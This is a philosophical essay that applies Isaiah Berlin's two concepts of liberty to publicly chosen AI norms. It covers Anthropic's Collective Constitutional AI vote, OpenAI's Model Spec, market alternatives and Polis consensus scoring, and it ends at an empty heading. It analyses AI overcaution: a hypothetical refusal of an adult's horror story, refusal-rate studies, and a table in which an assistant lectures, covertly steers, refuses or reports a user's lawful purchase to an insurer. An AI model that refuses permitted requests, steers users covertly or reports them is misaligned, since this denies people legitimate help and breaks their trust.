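# Who decides and how much is decided: majority rule and individual freedom in setting AI values

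## Berlin's two questions: who governs, and how far

Companies that build AI models decide what those models will say and do for users. Since 2023 some of them have tried to share that work with the public through surveys and online votes. Much of the debate about these efforts has been about who should make the rules, and less has been about how many matters the rules should settle and how many they should leave to each user. Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), a lecture he first gave at Oxford in 1958, that these two questions are independent in politics, because people who rule themselves may still leave each other very little freedom.

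Suppose an adult asks a chatbot for a really frightening horror story. The request is legal, and nobody else will read the story. The chatbot refuses or writes something tame, because the company trained it on principles that members of the public had voted for, and one of those principles favours the response that is "least scary".

That principle is real. It is number 52 of the 75 in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), which came out of an online vote by about 1,000 American adults. The refusal is hypothetical. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experimental model trained on the public's list tended to reframe contentious topics positively rather than refuse. Other principles on the list also weigh against refusing. Number 72 favours going along with the user's questions "without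 filter", and number 75 favours respect for human autonomy. It is hard to predict from the text alone how a model would weigh these against number 52. The case is still useful because nothing in the voting procedure would have prevented the refusal.

### Models, constitutions and defaults

The chatbot runs on a language model, a large neural network that produces text and whose behaviour is trained rather than programmed line by line. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes two main training steps in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts, some ability to reason and a number of biases. The company then fine-tunes the model by having human reviewers rate sample answers according to guidelines the company has written. The model generalises from these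 ratings to requests that nobody foresaw. Fine-tuning is the step in which a company can instil AI norms, the rules and values that govern what a model will say or do for its users.

In AI, a constitution is a written list of principles that a company uses to train a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses one in a method called Constitutional AI. According to Fortune (2026), the model criticises and revises its own responses using the principles, so the company does not rely solely on human feedback. Anthropic took the principles in its 2023 constitution from sources that included the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

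A default is what a model does unless a user, or a business deploying the model, changes the setting. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, separates defaults from "root-level" rules, which neither users nor businesses can override. If the horror story is mild only by default, the reader can ask for a nastier one and get it, but asking won't help if a root-level rule keeps it mild.

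A democratic-input programme is any organised process that asks members of the public which norms an AI should follow. OpenAI funded ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to try out democratic methods for deciding the rules of AI systems. Anthropic's vote was also a democratic-input programme, as was the survey in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people ranked sample answers. OpenAI then considered whether to change its rulebook.

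### The area of control and its source

Berlin gave the lecture when he took up Oxford's chair of social and political theory. It is his most discussed and most disputed text, according to the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Ricciardi, in *Berlin on Liberty*, thinks few political philosophers would deny that it is a classic, but also points out that Berlin was addressing a lay audience and wanted to give a broad overview more than a fine analysis. As a result, some of Berlin's terms are loose.

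Berlin observes that people use the word "freedom" for at least two different things. Negative liberty is the area within which a person can act without interference by other people, and the wider the area, the freer the person. Only other people can take it away. Someone who cannot jump ten feet high, or cannot follow the darker pages of Hegel, lacks an ability, and Berlin thinks it would be eccentric to call that person enslaved. (Whether a chatbot's refusal is interference in this sense is a separate question.) Positive liberty is being one's own master, which in politics means having a share in the power that rules one. Negative liberty therefore concerns the area of control, the matters that a rule covers, while positive liberty concerns the source of control, the people who make the rule.

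If negative liberty depends only on how wide the area is in which a person is left alone, a person can have plenty of it under any ruler who leaves that area wide. Berlin imagines a liberal-minded despot who may be unjust, encourage the wildest inequalities and care little for order, virtue or knowledge, and yet may curb his subjects' liberty less than many other regimes do, even though they have no say in how he rules. Citizens of a democracy, meanwhile, can vote by entirely proper procedures to remove liberties that the despot would have left alone. So answering "Who governs me?" does not answer "How far does government interfere with me?"

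Berlin claims only that individual liberty and democratic rule have no necessary connection. To establish this, he needs only a conceivable despotism that leaves people free and a conceivable democracy that does not. His claim would still be true if every democracy in history had been more liberal than every despotism, and it gives no reason to expect any particular vote to go badly for individuals. Likewise, someone who knows only that the public wrote an AI model's rules does not know whether the model will give the adult the horror story.

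Berlin explained most clearly why people confuse the two questions in a 1962 television interview, reprinted by the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library. He argued that a person who wants to be self-governing wants the source of authority to lie in "me", and for a member of a community "me" easily turns into "us". Once the authority is ours, its extent comes to seem comparatively unimportant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* illustrates the danger with a permanent, oppressed minority in a country under majority rule. Its members take part in the democratic process and belong to a society that controls its own affairs, so they are free on the collective reading of positive liberty. They are also oppressed, which is hard to reconcile with calling them free.

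### Constant and Mill on popular power

Berlin took much of this from nineteenth-century liberals, who were responding to the French Revolution, and he credits the French writer Benjamin Constant with seeing the conflict best. Constant's *On the Sovereignty of the People*, a chapter published in 1815, starts by accepting the principle of popular rule. Constant argues that law must express either the will of all or the will of some. If a few people claim the exclusive privilege of making it, they can appeal only to force, which confers no right, or to everyone's assent, in which case their power rests on the general will.

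Constant denies that this principle adds anything to the liberty of individuals. He holds that unlimited power is an evil whether one person, several or all hold it, and that it is a mistake to blame the holder: "It is the weapon and not the arm you must deal with severely." He thinks lovers of liberty made this mistake because they had watched a handful of men do great harm with immense power, and grew angry at the men rather than the power. They transferred the power to society as a whole when they should have destroyed it, and it went on doing as much harm as before. He also thinks that dividing power among several bodies is not enough by itself, because if the total power is unlimited, the bodies need only form a coalition to use it.

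Constant has another argument, against Rousseau, that applies rather well to democratic-input programmes. Rousseau held that a citizen who gives himself to all gives himself to no one, since everybody is in the same position and nobody has an interest in making it burdensome. Constant replies that "all" cannot act, so particular people must act in the name of all. The citizen has in fact given himself to those people, who are not in the same position as everyone else.

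A company that runs a democratic-input programme still decides which of the public's views to adopt. After its 2025 survey, OpenAI turned participants' rankings into proposals and reviewed them internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting others on grounds of principle or feasibility. One reason it did not simply follow the rankings was that participants had judged individual prompts without necessarily considering wider risks, such as large-scale political persuasion. OpenAI also acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with the people whose views they were meant to express. A user who accepts one of these norms because the public chose it is therefore also accepting OpenAI's interpretation of the public's views and its decision about which parts of that interpretation to use.

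Berlin reports John Stuart Mill's view that democratic self-government is at best the government of "each by the rest", and that the people who govern need not be the same people as those they govern. In Anthropic's vote, each participant was one of about 1,000 voters and cast 34 votes on average, while Huang and colleagues count 275 statements in the pool after moderation. Most participants therefore gave no opinion on most of the statements. People who use a model without having taken part in the vote, which for a widely used model would mean nearly everyone, have no share in the decision and are governed entirely by the rest.

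Constant and Mill were thinking about states, which can imprison people. A rule for a chatbot restricts people much less, and the reader in the example can still buy a horror novel. Constant and Mill's argument can still apply to this smaller power, because it requires only that we judge the extent of a power separately from the merits of whoever holds it. That seems as sensible for a company's rules as for a parliament's laws.

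### Rights and frontiers

If neither a kindly despot nor a popular assembly guarantees liberty, it needs some other guarantee. In the tradition of Constant, Mill and Tocqueville, as Berlin presents it, no society is free unless at least two principles govern it. The first is that only rights, not power, can be absolute, so everyone has an absolute right to refuse to behave inhumanly, whatever government they live under. The second is that there are frontiers within which people are inviolable. These frontiers are set by rules so old and so widely accepted that observing them is part of the idea of a normal human being. It would be absurd to suppose that a court or a sovereign body could repeal these rules by a formal procedure.

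Berlin's examples of crossing such a frontier include declaring someone guilty without a trial, punishing people under a retroactive law, ordering children to denounce their parents, torture, and the massacre of minorities. A tame ghost story does not belong on that list, and using the lecture to claim that principle 52 violates anyone's inviolable rights would misuse it. Constant's list is closer to what people do with chatbots, because it includes religious liberty and liberty of opinion. A publicly chosen norm that stopped a model from explaining an unpopular faith to someone who wanted to learn about it would be more serious than one that made its fiction dull.

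The horror reader's complaint rests on a wider demand, which Berlin ascribes to Mill and Constant, for as much non-interference as is compatible with the minimum demands of social life. He doubts that more than a small minority of people have ever made this demand. The lecture gives little guidance on where to draw the line in most cases between barbarism and an evening's reading. Berlin acknowledges that the frontier between private life and public authority is a matter "of argument, indeed of haggling".

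### What Berlin grants to the other side

A reader who knows only the despot may take Berlin for a sceptic about democracy, which would be unfair. He allows that self-government may, on the whole, protect civil liberties better than other regimes do, and he suggests that its chief value for liberals is perhaps as a means to that protection. This is a substantial concession. If it is right, a person who cares only about negative liberty still has a practical reason to want the public involved in setting AI norms, since a company that writes generous rules this year can write mean ones next year. (Some philosophers go further and hold that the despot's subjects are unfree even while the despot leaves them alone.)

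Berlin also treats positive liberty as a real end in its own right. The wish to take part in governing one's own life may be as deep as the wish for a free area of action, and perhaps older. He thinks it is central to the most powerful and morally just public movements of his time. People may even prefer rough treatment by their own government to tolerant treatment by outsiders who do not recognise them as equals. So a public that demands a say over AI may be asking for something valuable even if its participation would change none of the rules.

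Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, makes a complaint of this sort under the heading "Freedom, But Not Influence". Daly could choose which stories to read online but did not know why those stories had appeared. The complaint was about the source of control, so having many options on a screen did not answer it.

Finally, Berlin concedes that liberty is one good among several, and that justice, equality, security or happiness should sometimes take priority. Societies compel children to go to school and forbid public executions, and he regards both as curbs on freedom that people justify by appeal to other values. But he insists that a justified loss of freedom is still a loss: "A sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed." Suppose a large majority wants gentle chatbots, for the sake of children or people in distress, and suppose it is right.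 An adult who wanted a frightening story has still lost a small piece of freedom, if a refusal counts as interference at all. That adult may have good reason to put up with the rule because the public, themselves included, chose it, but that choice does not restore the lost freedom.

### Four arrangements for an AI's rules

The source and the area of control can vary separately, so there are four broad ways to set a model's norms. AI companies have given an example of each, though one is only a plan.

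The *Model Spec* comes closest to the liberal-minded despot. OpenAI writes it and has the last word on its contents, but says it tries to maximise users' freedom within the limits of safety by setting a relatively small number of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults. The model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, but should generally agree to "roast" a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse.

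The constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude in 2023 also came from a few people, but it reached further into the content and manner of answers. One of its 58 principles favours whatever would be "most unobjectionable if shared with children". Neither that document nor the public's list of 75 includes a way for users to switch a principle off. Anthropic estimates that the two overlap by roughly half in their concepts and values. The experiment changed who decided but kept how much they decided roughly fixed, because Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in the company's constitution and added publicly supported statements to the other until it had the same number. They did this mainly so that the training process would be likely to work without modification.

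The remaining arrangement, in which many people decide a little, appears in OpenAI's plan of February 2023. OpenAI proposed that the public help set the defaults and outer bounds, and that each user be able to customise the model "up to limits defined by society". Its later survey was a step towards this, but the company kept the power to decide.

Placing real documents in this grid takes some judgment, since "few" and "little" are matters of degree, but the grid helps to locate proposals. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly is a group chosen by lot to resemble the population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. The proposal would be a move from the upper row of the table to the lower one. It concerns the speed of AI development,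 which no individual could choose privately, so the column hardly matters. The column matters much more for rules about what a model may write for one adult at home.

| | The rules settle little | The rules settle much |
|---|---|---|
| **Few people decide** | The *Model Spec*: OpenAI fixes a small set of rules and lets users change many defaults | The company-written constitution of 2023: Anthropic chose 58 principles, including one on suitability for children |
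| **Many people decide** | The 2023 plan of OpenAI: the public helps to set outer bounds and each user customises the model within them | The public constitution of 2023: about 1,000 Americans voted on the statements behind 75 principles, including "least scary" |

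## When a rule for an AI limits a person's freedom

How much a model's rules decide matters to negative liberty only if those rules can restrict someone, and there is a fair case that they can't. When a chatbot declines to write a frightening story, nobody fines the reader or takes a book away from them. On this view, the company has only failed to supply something, like a baker who doesn't sell sausages, and its customers have lost nothing that belonged to them.

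### Removing an option or failing to supply one

Berlin thinks a person is unfree to the degree that other people stop them from doing what they "could otherwise do". Applying this definition requires a baseline, which is what the person could have done if nobody had interfered. For an AI model, there are several possible baselines.

The horror reader can buy a story, write one or pay someone to write it, so they have lost nothing compared with a world that has no chatbots. They have still lost a story that the same chatbot could have written if people at the company hadn't trained it not to. (If the story is tame only because the model is a poor writer, nobody has interfered with anyone.) But if withholding something on purpose were enough to limit a person's liberty, a bookseller who could stock horror and prefers not to would also limit it, and few people would say that. The people who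 work at an AI company also have some claim not to produce gore for strangers, and forcing them to would interfere with them.

Berlin's discussion of poverty offers a better baseline. He considers a man who is too poor to buy a loaf of bread, though no law forbids him to buy it. If his poverty were like lameness, people would not naturally call it a lack of freedom. They do call it that when they believe he lacks money because of arrangements other people have made, under which others have it. The description therefore depends on a theory of what causes his poverty, and someone who rejects that theory will think he is unfortunate but not coerced.

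The same reasoning applies when an AI refuses a request. By itself, the refusal is a gap in what one company offers. It becomes part of an obstacle when other people have made the user dependent on that assistant, for example because an employer blocks the alternatives or shops have stopped taking orders any other way. Whether a norm limits anyone's freedom is therefore largely a factual question about what else the user can do, and the answer can change even if the norm doesn't.

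### Steingrüber and Baum on coercion

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reach a similar view with a different argument. They ask whether ethics experts or the people an AI affects should choose its norms. Reasonable people disagree about what an AI should do, whether such questions have correct answers, and how anyone could find them. Someone who was certain of the right norms could justify imposing them by showing that they were right. Nobody has that certainty, so imposing norms needs another justification. Supporters of democracy hope to provide a political one, that everyone affected had a say.

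Steingrüber and Baum are cautious about the claim that giving people a say would produce better norms. The usual argument for it is Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a majority becomes almost certain to choose correctly as the number of voters grows, provided that voters judge independently and are more likely to be right than wrong. Real voters almost never meet those conditions, and the same theorem could be used to support an electorate of experts. It also assumes that a correct answer exists, which is in doubt here.

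Steingrüber and Baum are more interested in the claim that rule by experts wrongs people whatever its results, either by giving some people illegitimate authority over others or by coercing them. Authority is the power to give people real reasons to act by commanding them, as a teacher can within limits. Coercive power is the power to restrict people's freedom to act, as the police can. An AI's norms rarely involve commands. A self-driving car with a built-in speed limit, for example, restricts how fast its passenger can travel without ordering the passenger to do anything. They conclude that coercion is the more pressing worry.

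They also hold that whoever sets the norms is the coercer, and that the AI is only the means. They compare this to an abusive relationship in which one person limits what the other can do with a bank account. The restriction is still coercive even though the bank applies it. This fits Berlin's view that only people can take liberty away. Their position is awkward for democratic-input programmes, because if the public sets a norm that coerces someone, the public is the coercer, along with the company that interpreted the public's answers.

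To show that democracy is better than expert rule on this ground, its supporters have to establish four propositions. The first is that an AI's norms can coerce users. Steingrüber and Baum grant for the sake of argument that this is possible in principle. Whether it happens depends on the circumstances, since a person who can easily act as they wish in some other way is not coerced. If people can go elsewhere, a supermarket that sells only vegan products does not coerce its customers, and neither does a bowling club that bans skirts for men and trousers for women.

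Supporters must then show that the coercion would be unjustified. They would naturally argue that coercion is wrong unless something justifies it, and that nothing can justify it when we are uncertain about morality. But if we are that uncertain, it is unclear why we should be sure that coercion is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum allow that the uncertainty may be uneven, so that people can be confident about coercion and unsure about much else. Another difficulty is that philosophers have designed decision rules for acting under moral uncertainty, and these might justify coercion. One of them, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", scores each option under each moral theory, weights the scores by how likely each theory is to be correct, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose we give a 30% chance to a theory that scores buying meat at −10 and a 70% chance to one that scores it at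 +1, with not buying at zero on both. Buying meat gets 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 1 = −2.3, so an assistant that followed the rule would refuse, even though buying scores higher than not buying under the more likely theory. If the rule is sound, it justifies the norm without any vote.

The third proposition is that a democratic procedure can supply the missing justification. Steingrüber and Baum see a bootstrapping problem here, because every recognisably democratic procedure rests on moral assumptions, such as that votes should be equal or that deliberation should include everyone, and some of the people affected may reasonably reject them. An unjustified procedure cannot justify its results. They also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator", too little to regulate an AI effectively. Somebody would then have to add norms, and people who had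 not agreed to them could again complain of coercion.

Finally, supporters must show that expert rule cannot avoid illegitimate coercion. Steingrüber and Baum also doubt this. Experts could justify their norms with a decision rule like the one above, or society could ensure that several differently aligned AIs are always available for every purpose, so nobody's norms would coerce anyone. They favour mixtures of expert judgment and public input, with safeguards against AI monopolies and against AI systems that are too alike.

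None of these objections is decisive, and Steingrüber and Baum do not present them as such. The proposal about several AIs seems the most important, because a real choice of assistants would remove coercion, whereas a successful vote would justify it and leave it in place. Steingrüber and Baum do not cite Berlin, but his distinction explains the difference, since a vote changes who is in control and a choice of assistants reduces how much is controlled. They regard thin agreement as a weakness, but it has an advantage in Berlin's terms. If people can agree on only a few norms, a rulebook limited to those norms leaves a good deal to the individual.

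### The assistant that will not buy meat

Their main example is an AI assistant that will not let its user buy meat, because that is against its norms. Suppose an adult asks it to order lamb.

If many assistants are available and their norms differ, the user can open another one and order the lamb, or go to the shop. This takes perhaps a few minutes. Steingrüber and Baum would say that nobody has coerced the user, and that seems right, but on Berlin's usage the user may still have lost a little freedom. Berlin holds that interference makes a person unfree to some degree, and reserves the word "coerced" for cases in which other people shrink the area of free action below a certain minimum.

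Suppose one assistant dominates. Most people use it for shopping, and it holds their payment details, addresses and past orders. Other assistants exist, but switching takes an afternoon, and some shops have let their own websites decay because few customers visit them. Steingrüber and Baum's test is whether the user can get the meat without great opportunity cost, and the answer varies from person to person. Somebody who lives above a butcher's shop loses almost nothing, but a blind user who relies on the assistant to read and fill in order forms may lose most of their practical ability to buy meat. So a large market share does not settle whether a norm coerces, and a norm may coerce some users of a product and not others.

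In the last version, the assistant is the required way to shop, either by law or because every shop has adopted it. The user then cannot buy lamb, or can do so only with great difficulty, and the norm works like a ban on meat that no legislature passed. Steingrüber and Baum would call the norm-setter the coercer. I think that is incomplete, because the company wrote the norm but the state or the shops made the assistant unavoidable.

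 It took both decisions to close the option, and reversing either one would reopen it.

### Whether users can go elsewhere

The market in 2026 looks more like the first two versions of the example than the last. Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) puts ChatGPT's monthly users at over a billion even after the fall. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) gives the underlying estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower: 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Google's Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, with every other company below 5%. The market is far more concentrated when measured by sessions instead of users. According to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), ChatGPT had about 61 billion of the 76 billion sessions across six chatbots in September. Both estimates can be right if many people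 have tried another assistant but do most things with ChatGPT, which would suggest habit or preference rather than coercion.

Having several companies to choose from helps only if their models differ in what they refuse, and recent tests suggest that they do. The Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* reports that xAI's Grok 4 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyers, while models from Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek refused more often when the target was a repressive government. SpeechMap, a project that tests models with requests for contentious writing, found that one version of Grok complied fully with 98.2% of them. Anthropic's average, weighted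 towards its recent models, was 39.3%.

Models also differ on more specialised and dangerous requests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models with prompts about biological research, refusal rates among models from companies other than Anthropic ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and Anthropic's models were more likely to refuse than the rest. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would produce persuasive content on harmful topics such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always did.

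The rankings are not very reliable. An earlier SpeechMap leaderboard placed OpenAI 16th out of 19 developers and Mistral, a French company, second. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 second out of eight chatbots and Mistral's model sixth. The projects used different prompts and models. SpeechMap also relies on an AI judge, which introduces error. Most pairs of candidate judges disagreed on roughly a fifth of sample answers, although the overall scores changed little when the project switched judges. A user therefore cannot rely on one ranking to choose a suitable assistant. But all of these tests found large differences between models, so switching assistants can still be worthwhile.

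Open-weight models give people another way to avoid a restriction. Their developers publish the learned parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot later change the norms of that copy. Mistral 3 Large scored 98.1% on SpeechMap's test, and Mistral has also released smaller permissive models that people can run on their own machines. However, open-weight models are not necessarily permissive. The two most restrictive chatbots in The Future of Free Speech's ranking, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, are open-weight models.

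Some users will still find it hard to leave. A bank or app developer chooses the model behind its customer-service tool or writing app, and the user may not know which one it is. A refusal can also mislead people about its cause. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes models that refused to write a flyer, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, and then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. Someone who believed the stated policy might conclude that every assistant had one. Arguing with the model is also becoming less useful. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of 60 models, found that newer ones hold their position more often when a user pushes back.

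Companies can also change their norms quickly. When SpeechMap reported a drop in compliance by a new Grok model, xAI edited the model's hidden instructions, and one version's compliance score rose from 77.9% to 97.9%. The company could have tightened the rules just as easily. On present evidence, an adult who wants a horror story at home can easily get one elsewhere. An employee whose workplace allows only one assistant has fewer options, but only while at work.

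### From tone to reporting

So far the norm has led to a plain refusal, but norms can affect a user in milder or harsher ways. The table shows six of these effects, using the order for lamb as the example.

| How the norm affects the user | What the assistant does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Orders the lamb and adds a disapproving remark | Everything, with a lecture |
| Steering | Argues for lentils, or lists them first | Everything, if they notice the steering |
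| Default | Orders a plant-based substitute unless told otherwise | Everything, after asking |
| Refusal | Will not help to find or choose meat | Find it some other way |
| Refusal to act as agent | Names a good butcher but will not place the order | Place the order personally, if the shop allows it |
| Reporting | Tells someone else, such as a health insurer, about the order | Buy the lamb and face the consequences |

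The tone of a refusal can make a service unpleasant, but in Berlin's terms it takes away no freedom beyond what the refusal itself takes, because it closes no further options. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that OpenAI's models had moved from apologetic refusals towards ones that judge the request and redirect the user. Anthropic's earliest tested model was already judgmental, and both companies' models now apologise less. An adult who is lectured as well as refused may reasonably be annoyed.

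Steering is harder to rank. The Future of Free Speech found that outright refusals had become rare in its tests, but that models sometimes argued against what the user had asked for. If the user can see this happening, it is only an unwanted opinion. Hidden steering is worse, because a reader who receives a quietly softened horror story may assume it is the best the model can do and never try another model. After a refusal, they would at least know to look elsewhere. Berlin writes, in a passage on Kant, that it denies people's humanity to manipulate them towards goals they do not see, even for their own good. That is a reason not to rank norms only by how many options they close off.

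Defaults restrict users little if users know about them and can change them. The difference between refusing to give information and refusing to act will probably matter more as people hand over more errands to assistants. A user whose assistant won't discuss meat can easily find the information elsewhere, but may have no other convenient way to order meat if the assistant refuses to do it.

Reporting differs from everything above it in the table because it can leave the user worse off than if they had never used the assistant. An assistant that passes a user's private request to someone with power over them has done more than fail to supply a service, so the question of baselines hardly arises. Switching assistants afterwards does not help, and people who suspect that an assistant reports on them may stop asking it about things that are legal. There can be good reasons for a reporting norm,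 such as a credible threat to someone's life, but they must outweigh a real loss of liberty.

### How much freedom a norm takes

In the main text of the lecture, Berlin measures a society's freedom partly by "the number and importance of the paths" that it keeps open. In a footnote, he lists five measures of an individual's freedom: how many possibilities are open, how easy or difficult each is to realise, how important they are in the person's plan of life, how far deliberate human acts open and close them, and what value the person's society places on them. He warns that possibilities cannot be counted like apples and that any overall judgment will be imprecise.

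By these measures, the "least scary" principle takes very little freedom from most horror readers. They can read a great many other stories, another assistant will probably write the missing one, and few people's life plans depend on it. The principle clearly does badly on only one measure, because people chose it deliberately. A novelist who drafts with the assistant every day loses more, because the work matters to them and changing tools in the middle of a book is a nuisance.

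An AI's refusal to write a protest flyer can limit a person's freedom more than its refusal to write a ghost story. Both refusals close off equally few options, and a determined protester can write a flyer by hand. But political protest may be central to that person's life, and liberal societies value it highly. Most of the tests above count refusals, which gives the flyer and the ghost story equal weight. A refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of lost freedom unless someone also asks what the refused requests were for.

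### Company norms and state norms

A company's norm covers only its own models, and users can often switch to another provider. A norm that the state imposes on every provider removes those alternatives all at once. It also makes the dispute about baselines much easier to settle. If a law forbids assistants to write frightening stories, it may stop a willing company from writing one for an adult who wants to read it. The state then interferes with that adult's choice, rather than merely failing to supply the story. Some people might evade the law by using open-weight models, but that carries risks that switching chatbots does not.

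States may want such laws because a norm meant to protect third parties works poorly if it binds only the companies that choose it. The variety of models that protects the horror reader also helps someone who wants to radicalise others, since that person can leave a strict model for the permissive one that Kowal and colleagues tested. There is no comparable need for every provider to follow a norm meant to spare an adult from an unpleasant story.

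The two kinds of norm can be hard to tell apart. The Oversight Board found that models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and poems about places that enforce laws against political criticism, including China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, compared with 14% for places that do not. It sent the requests from Australia, where those laws do not apply. Gemini 3 Pro refused one flyer on the ground that it could not violate Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. The Board calls the pattern possible "censorship-by-proxy", but it could not tell whether the pattern came from the companies' choices, biases in the training data, or both. It tested the underlying models in English with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so results may differ in the companies' own apps.

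The uncertainty about causes matters on only some readings of Berlin. He first writes that coercion implies deliberate interference, and a little later that the criterion of oppression is the part other people play in frustrating one's wishes, "with or without the intention of doing so". If intention is necessary, a refusal that nobody planned is closer to a product defect than to coercion. If intention is not necessary, foreign censors may have slightly reduced the freedom of an Australian they had never heard of. Even then, the Australian could have turned to one of the models that refused no flyers. A law binding every provider would have removed that option.

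The stakes of a democratic-input programme depend partly on how easily people can avoid the norms it produces. A company that consults the public about one model can restrict only that model's users, most of whom can leave. A national assembly whose recommendations became law would have a much better claim to speak for the public, but its norms would also be much harder to escape. Companies could have a similar effect without any law if they all adopted the same publicly chosen norms. Each could truthfully say that it had listened to the public, but if those norms ruled out frightening stories, a reader who wanted one could not get it from another company.

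## Collective Constitutional AI: a thousand Americans write rules for a model

The "least scary" principle comes from an experiment Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that tries to give the public more influence over AI. Huang and colleagues, who published the full account in 2024, believed theirs was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. The models are long obsolete, but the experiment is still worth examining in detail because the researchers disclosed most of their decisions, including several they were unsure about.

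### How people voted

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Its tools could not balance the sample by race. A screening questionnaire admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it, because people in unscreened pilots had submitted confused or off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But people can hear of ChatGPT without discussing AI, so the sample probably leaned towards people interested in the subject.

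The participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote on one another's statements. They could agree with a statement, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They could not discuss anything with each other. Altogether they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers started the process with 21 "seed" statements of their own, to show people what a suitable statement looked like. They adapted seven from the constitution Anthropic had already written for Claude, and labelled eight as potentially controversial. Huang and colleagues think the seed statements made little difference to the result, since only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. That may be right for the list as a whole, but it is less reassuring about liberty, because the researchers wrote several of the statements that bear most directly on it.

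CIP alone moderated the submissions. According to Huang and colleagues, it removed statements for reasons that included hatefulness, duplication, irrelevance and technical infeasibility, leaving 275. CIP removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because chatbots at the time could not report anything. An assistant that can send emails and place orders could report its user, so a similar vote today would probably have to include this proposal. CIP also removed a statement that would have restricted people with criminal records from using AI. Participants therefore never voted on two proposals that could have greatly reduced some people's freedom, although the moderation criteria did not mention freedom.

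### Group-aware consensus

The researchers ranked statements by group-aware consensus, a score that Polis's developers designed to find statements that different kinds of people support. A simple majority rule would have let 51% of participants impose a principle on the other 49%.

Polis first sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote. Each participant's votes are a position in a space with one dimension for every statement. A statistical method called principal component analysis reduces this to a map with two dimensions, keeping as much of the variation between people as it can, and a clustering method then divides the people on the map into groups. In this experiment there were two. For a statement s, the score is the product, over all groups g, of the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees:

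GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s)

With two groups, this means multiplying one group's rate of agreement by the other's. The result ranges from 0, when no one in at least one group agrees with the statement, to 1, when everyone in both groups agrees. A pass lowers the result as much as a disagreement does, because the formula counts only agreement.

The cut-off was a score of about 0.723, chosen so that the public constitution would have as many ideas as Anthropic's own. The table applies this cut-off to three made-up statements.

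| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 0.765 | Included |
| 95% | 70% | 0.665 | Left out |
| 95% | 95% | 0.90 | Included, though one person in twenty does not agree |

The statement in the middle row would easily win any ordinary vote. It fails here because three in ten members of group B do not support it, and near-unanimous support in group A cannot make up for that. The score does protect a minority that votes together. CIP's *Community Models*, which describes a later project that used the same score, goes further and calls it a method that "prevents the tyranny of the majority".

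That claim is too strong if the minority consists of scattered individuals. Suppose there are 1,000 participants, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. If 95% of group A and 70% of group B agree with a statement, 75 people withhold their support and the statement fails. If 88% of each group agree, more people, 120, withhold their support, but the statement passes with a score of 0.77 because they are spread evenly across the groups.

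People who like frightening fiction are probably spread out in this way. Polis would put them in a group of their own only if they also voted alike on many other statements, and horror readers have no obvious reason to agree about medical advice or political balance. Since neither group's agreement can exceed 100%, any statement that scores 0.723 must have at least 72.3% support in each group. More than a quarter of one group could still withhold support if the other were unanimous, or almost 15% of each group could.

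The threshold followed from the length of Anthropic's existing list, not from a judgment about how much agreement a rule needs before a company may impose it on people who object. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point and that they could have chosen another cut-off. The median statement scored 0.70, so the threshold fell close to the middle of the pool, and a slightly shorter or longer list would have changed which norms counted as the public's choice.

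Chance may also have affected which statements near the cutoff made it in. If all the votes went to the 275 statements that passed moderation, each statement received about 139 on average, or about 70 from each group if the groups were equal in size. An agreement rate of 85% among 70 voters has a standard error of roughly four percentage points. With a different sample, a statement that scored 0.70 might easily have ranked above one that scored 0.74.

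Other researchers have questioned the score on more general grounds. *Community by Design* (2025) calls it "largely ad hoc". One reason to agree is that the result depends on how many groups the software finds. If 90% of every group supports a statement, it scores 0.73 with three groups and gets in, but 0.66 with four groups and does not, although exactly the same share of people supports it. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, also cites a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary that used a different voting method than by Polis's own. (There are several other ways to protect minorities in a vote, with different strengths.)

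### From statements to training

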